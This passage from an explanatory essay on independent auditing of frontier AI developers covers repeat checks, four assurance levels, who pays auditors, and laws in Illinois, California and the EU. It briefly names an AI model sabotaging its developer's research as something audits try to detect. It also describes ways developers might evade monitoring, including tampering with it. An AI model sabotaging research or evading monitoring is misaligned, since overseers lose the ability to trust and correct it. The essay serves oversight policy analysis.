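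The repeat reading is the hardest part to copy for AI. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and any competent laboratory could check a reading against it. There is no agreed measure of AI safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many approaches to evaluating AI lack concrete standards.

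Repeat checks would still work for some narrow claims. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refuses 99% of a defined set of dangerous requests, and a second team tries 200 new requests from the same set. If the second team questions a report whenever it sees five or more failures, it will wrongly question about 5% of accurate reports and catch about 97% of reports on models whose true refusal rate is 95%. Both teams have to test the same version of the model, and a cryptographic commitment could help show that they did.

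For broader claims, such as whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, two honest teams could easily disagree. An accuracy bonus might then reward auditors for guessing what the second team would say. If both teams used the same weak test, they could agree and still be wrong, just as two laboratories running the standard emissions test would both have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars.

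AI also has far fewer auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, and many specialise in one kind of risk. If only two organisations could test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a lottery would give the developer its preferred one half the time. Changing auditors often would also mean that each new auditor needs months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex.

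Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Where no authority can fine an AI developer or stop a release, a more truthful audit will change the developer's behaviour only if customers, insurers or investors respond to it.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an AI audit need to know how much of it rests on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The table summarises the levels and includes rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

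| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with samples of test logs, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | Careless safety work and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
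| 3, high | Years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

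A developer might test ten variants in private and report only the best. An auditor at Level 1 would probably accept the developer's account of its testing. An auditor at Level 2 could notice the other nine variants if they appeared in the sampled logs. An auditor at Level 3 would compare the logs with records of all the developer's computing, which would make the nine tests harder to hide. An auditor at Level 4 would also have evidence from the hardware that nobody had forged those records.

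In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 achievable and expected Level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Level 3 appeared very difficult at the time and Level 4 infeasible, because both need tools that did not yet work well enough. To rule out an undisclosed training run, an auditor has to account for how a developer used its computing power, which is technically hard. Level 4 also needs records that nobody can secretly alter, hardware that can produce proof of what it ran, and destructive tests of hardware samples to check for tampering.

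Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, but they marked both dates as uncertain. Much work remains, because the proofs of training described earlier covered only small image classifiers and recommendation systems. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic goes well beyond Level 1 but excludes the models' architecture, whereas Level 3 would give auditors authority to examine any system or decision.

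Level 3 is also the first level that requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Lower levels rely more on disclosure, on waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer, and on auditors having several clients. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that payment needs to be dealt with before Level 3. Auditors there misreported simple measurements, and auditors at Level 1 or 2 have more room for judgement, which gives them more ways to be lenient without obviously lying. Brundage and colleagues seem to share some of this concern, since they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, whatever the level.

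### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company but do not recommend one, because so little evidence exists on how they perform:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to look for the very worst outcomes.
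- A regulator could run a central fund, which comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. It would work only as well as the regulator that chose the auditors.
- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, and they would want an accurate answer. But a bank that paid for an audit would also be helping every competitor that read it, so each might wait for another to pay.
- A levy on the whole industry could pay. If an industry body ran it, developers might jointly favour lenient auditors, so an independent administrator would be safer.

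Cost should not be an obstacle. If Level 3 audits cost $5 million a year per developer, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million a year, a small sum for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

Limiting an auditor's reliance on any one client is harder in an industry as small as AI. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor with only five clients, all AI companies that paid the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

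Changing who pays the auditor would not remove personal ties between auditors and developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Others reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well qualified to test models. Auditors could at least disclose such ties, and someone outside the developer could decide which ones disqualify an auditor.

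Curi also describes Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. This would reverse the usual bias, because a competitor gains from finding faults. But the competitor might exaggerate them, and few companies would show a competitor enough to make the review useful. Two companies could also agree to review each other leniently.

Somebody has to check the auditors' work, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. It could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. If it also repeated a random share of the tests, it would add something like Gujarat's repeat checks.

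### What current rules require

Few rules for AI developers have the features tested in Gujarat. The table compares two American state laws, the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary American agreement.

| Rule | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Cost of a false statement by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Presumably the developer | Readers of published results | A penalty, with a separate amount for repeat violations |
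| California SB 53 | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, official evaluations | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | Courts can review resulting fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No body with legal powers | No legal penalty |

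Illinois has gone furthest among American states. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and compulsory audits start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer therefore chooses its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

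The developer also has a large say in the standard the auditor applies. The law firm Akerman describes the auditor's task as determining whether developers follow their own stated safety protocols. A developer with demanding protocols might therefore fail an honest audit that a developer with vague or easy protocols could pass.

Other parts of the Illinois law could expose a lenient auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). If an auditor approved a developer's safeguards and a serious incident followed, officials could compare the audit report with the incident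 report. But incidents are rare and come too late for this comparison to replace a repeat check.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither this law nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires annual independent audits. According to Akerman, neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

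Without such checks, California's penalty is a weak deterrent. By the earlier formula, if officials catch one false statement in five, a fine of $1 million deters a lie only if the developer would gain less than $250,000 from it. A developer might also fear for its reputation and could face several penalties at once, but a false claim that helped sell a leading model could be worth far more than $250,000.

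In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence in some lawsuits. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's approval, but developers would have chosen among the approved bodies, which might have competed for their business by being less demanding. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. That would have helped the state find bad auditors, but whoever commissioned an audit would still have chosen and paid the auditor.

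The EU comes closest to taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission could fine a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for giving misleading information or refusing access. If it caught one false statement in five, and the developer gained nothing from those it caught, a fine of that size would deter lies worth up to €150 million to the developer.

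However, the Commission uses this power only to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate serious risks. Routine evaluations fall under a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Since signatories find their own assessors, routine evaluations under the code have the same weakness as audits in Illinois.

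The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits six large technology companies to internal controls and an external auditor. It is voluntary, and the companies presumably choose and pay the auditors themselves. Eleven days earlier, Curi had reported that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. Henry Papadatos, who runs the evaluation group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures were good but depended on their goodwill. The accord also depends on goodwill, because it sets no legal penalty for replacing a critical auditor with a more lenient one.
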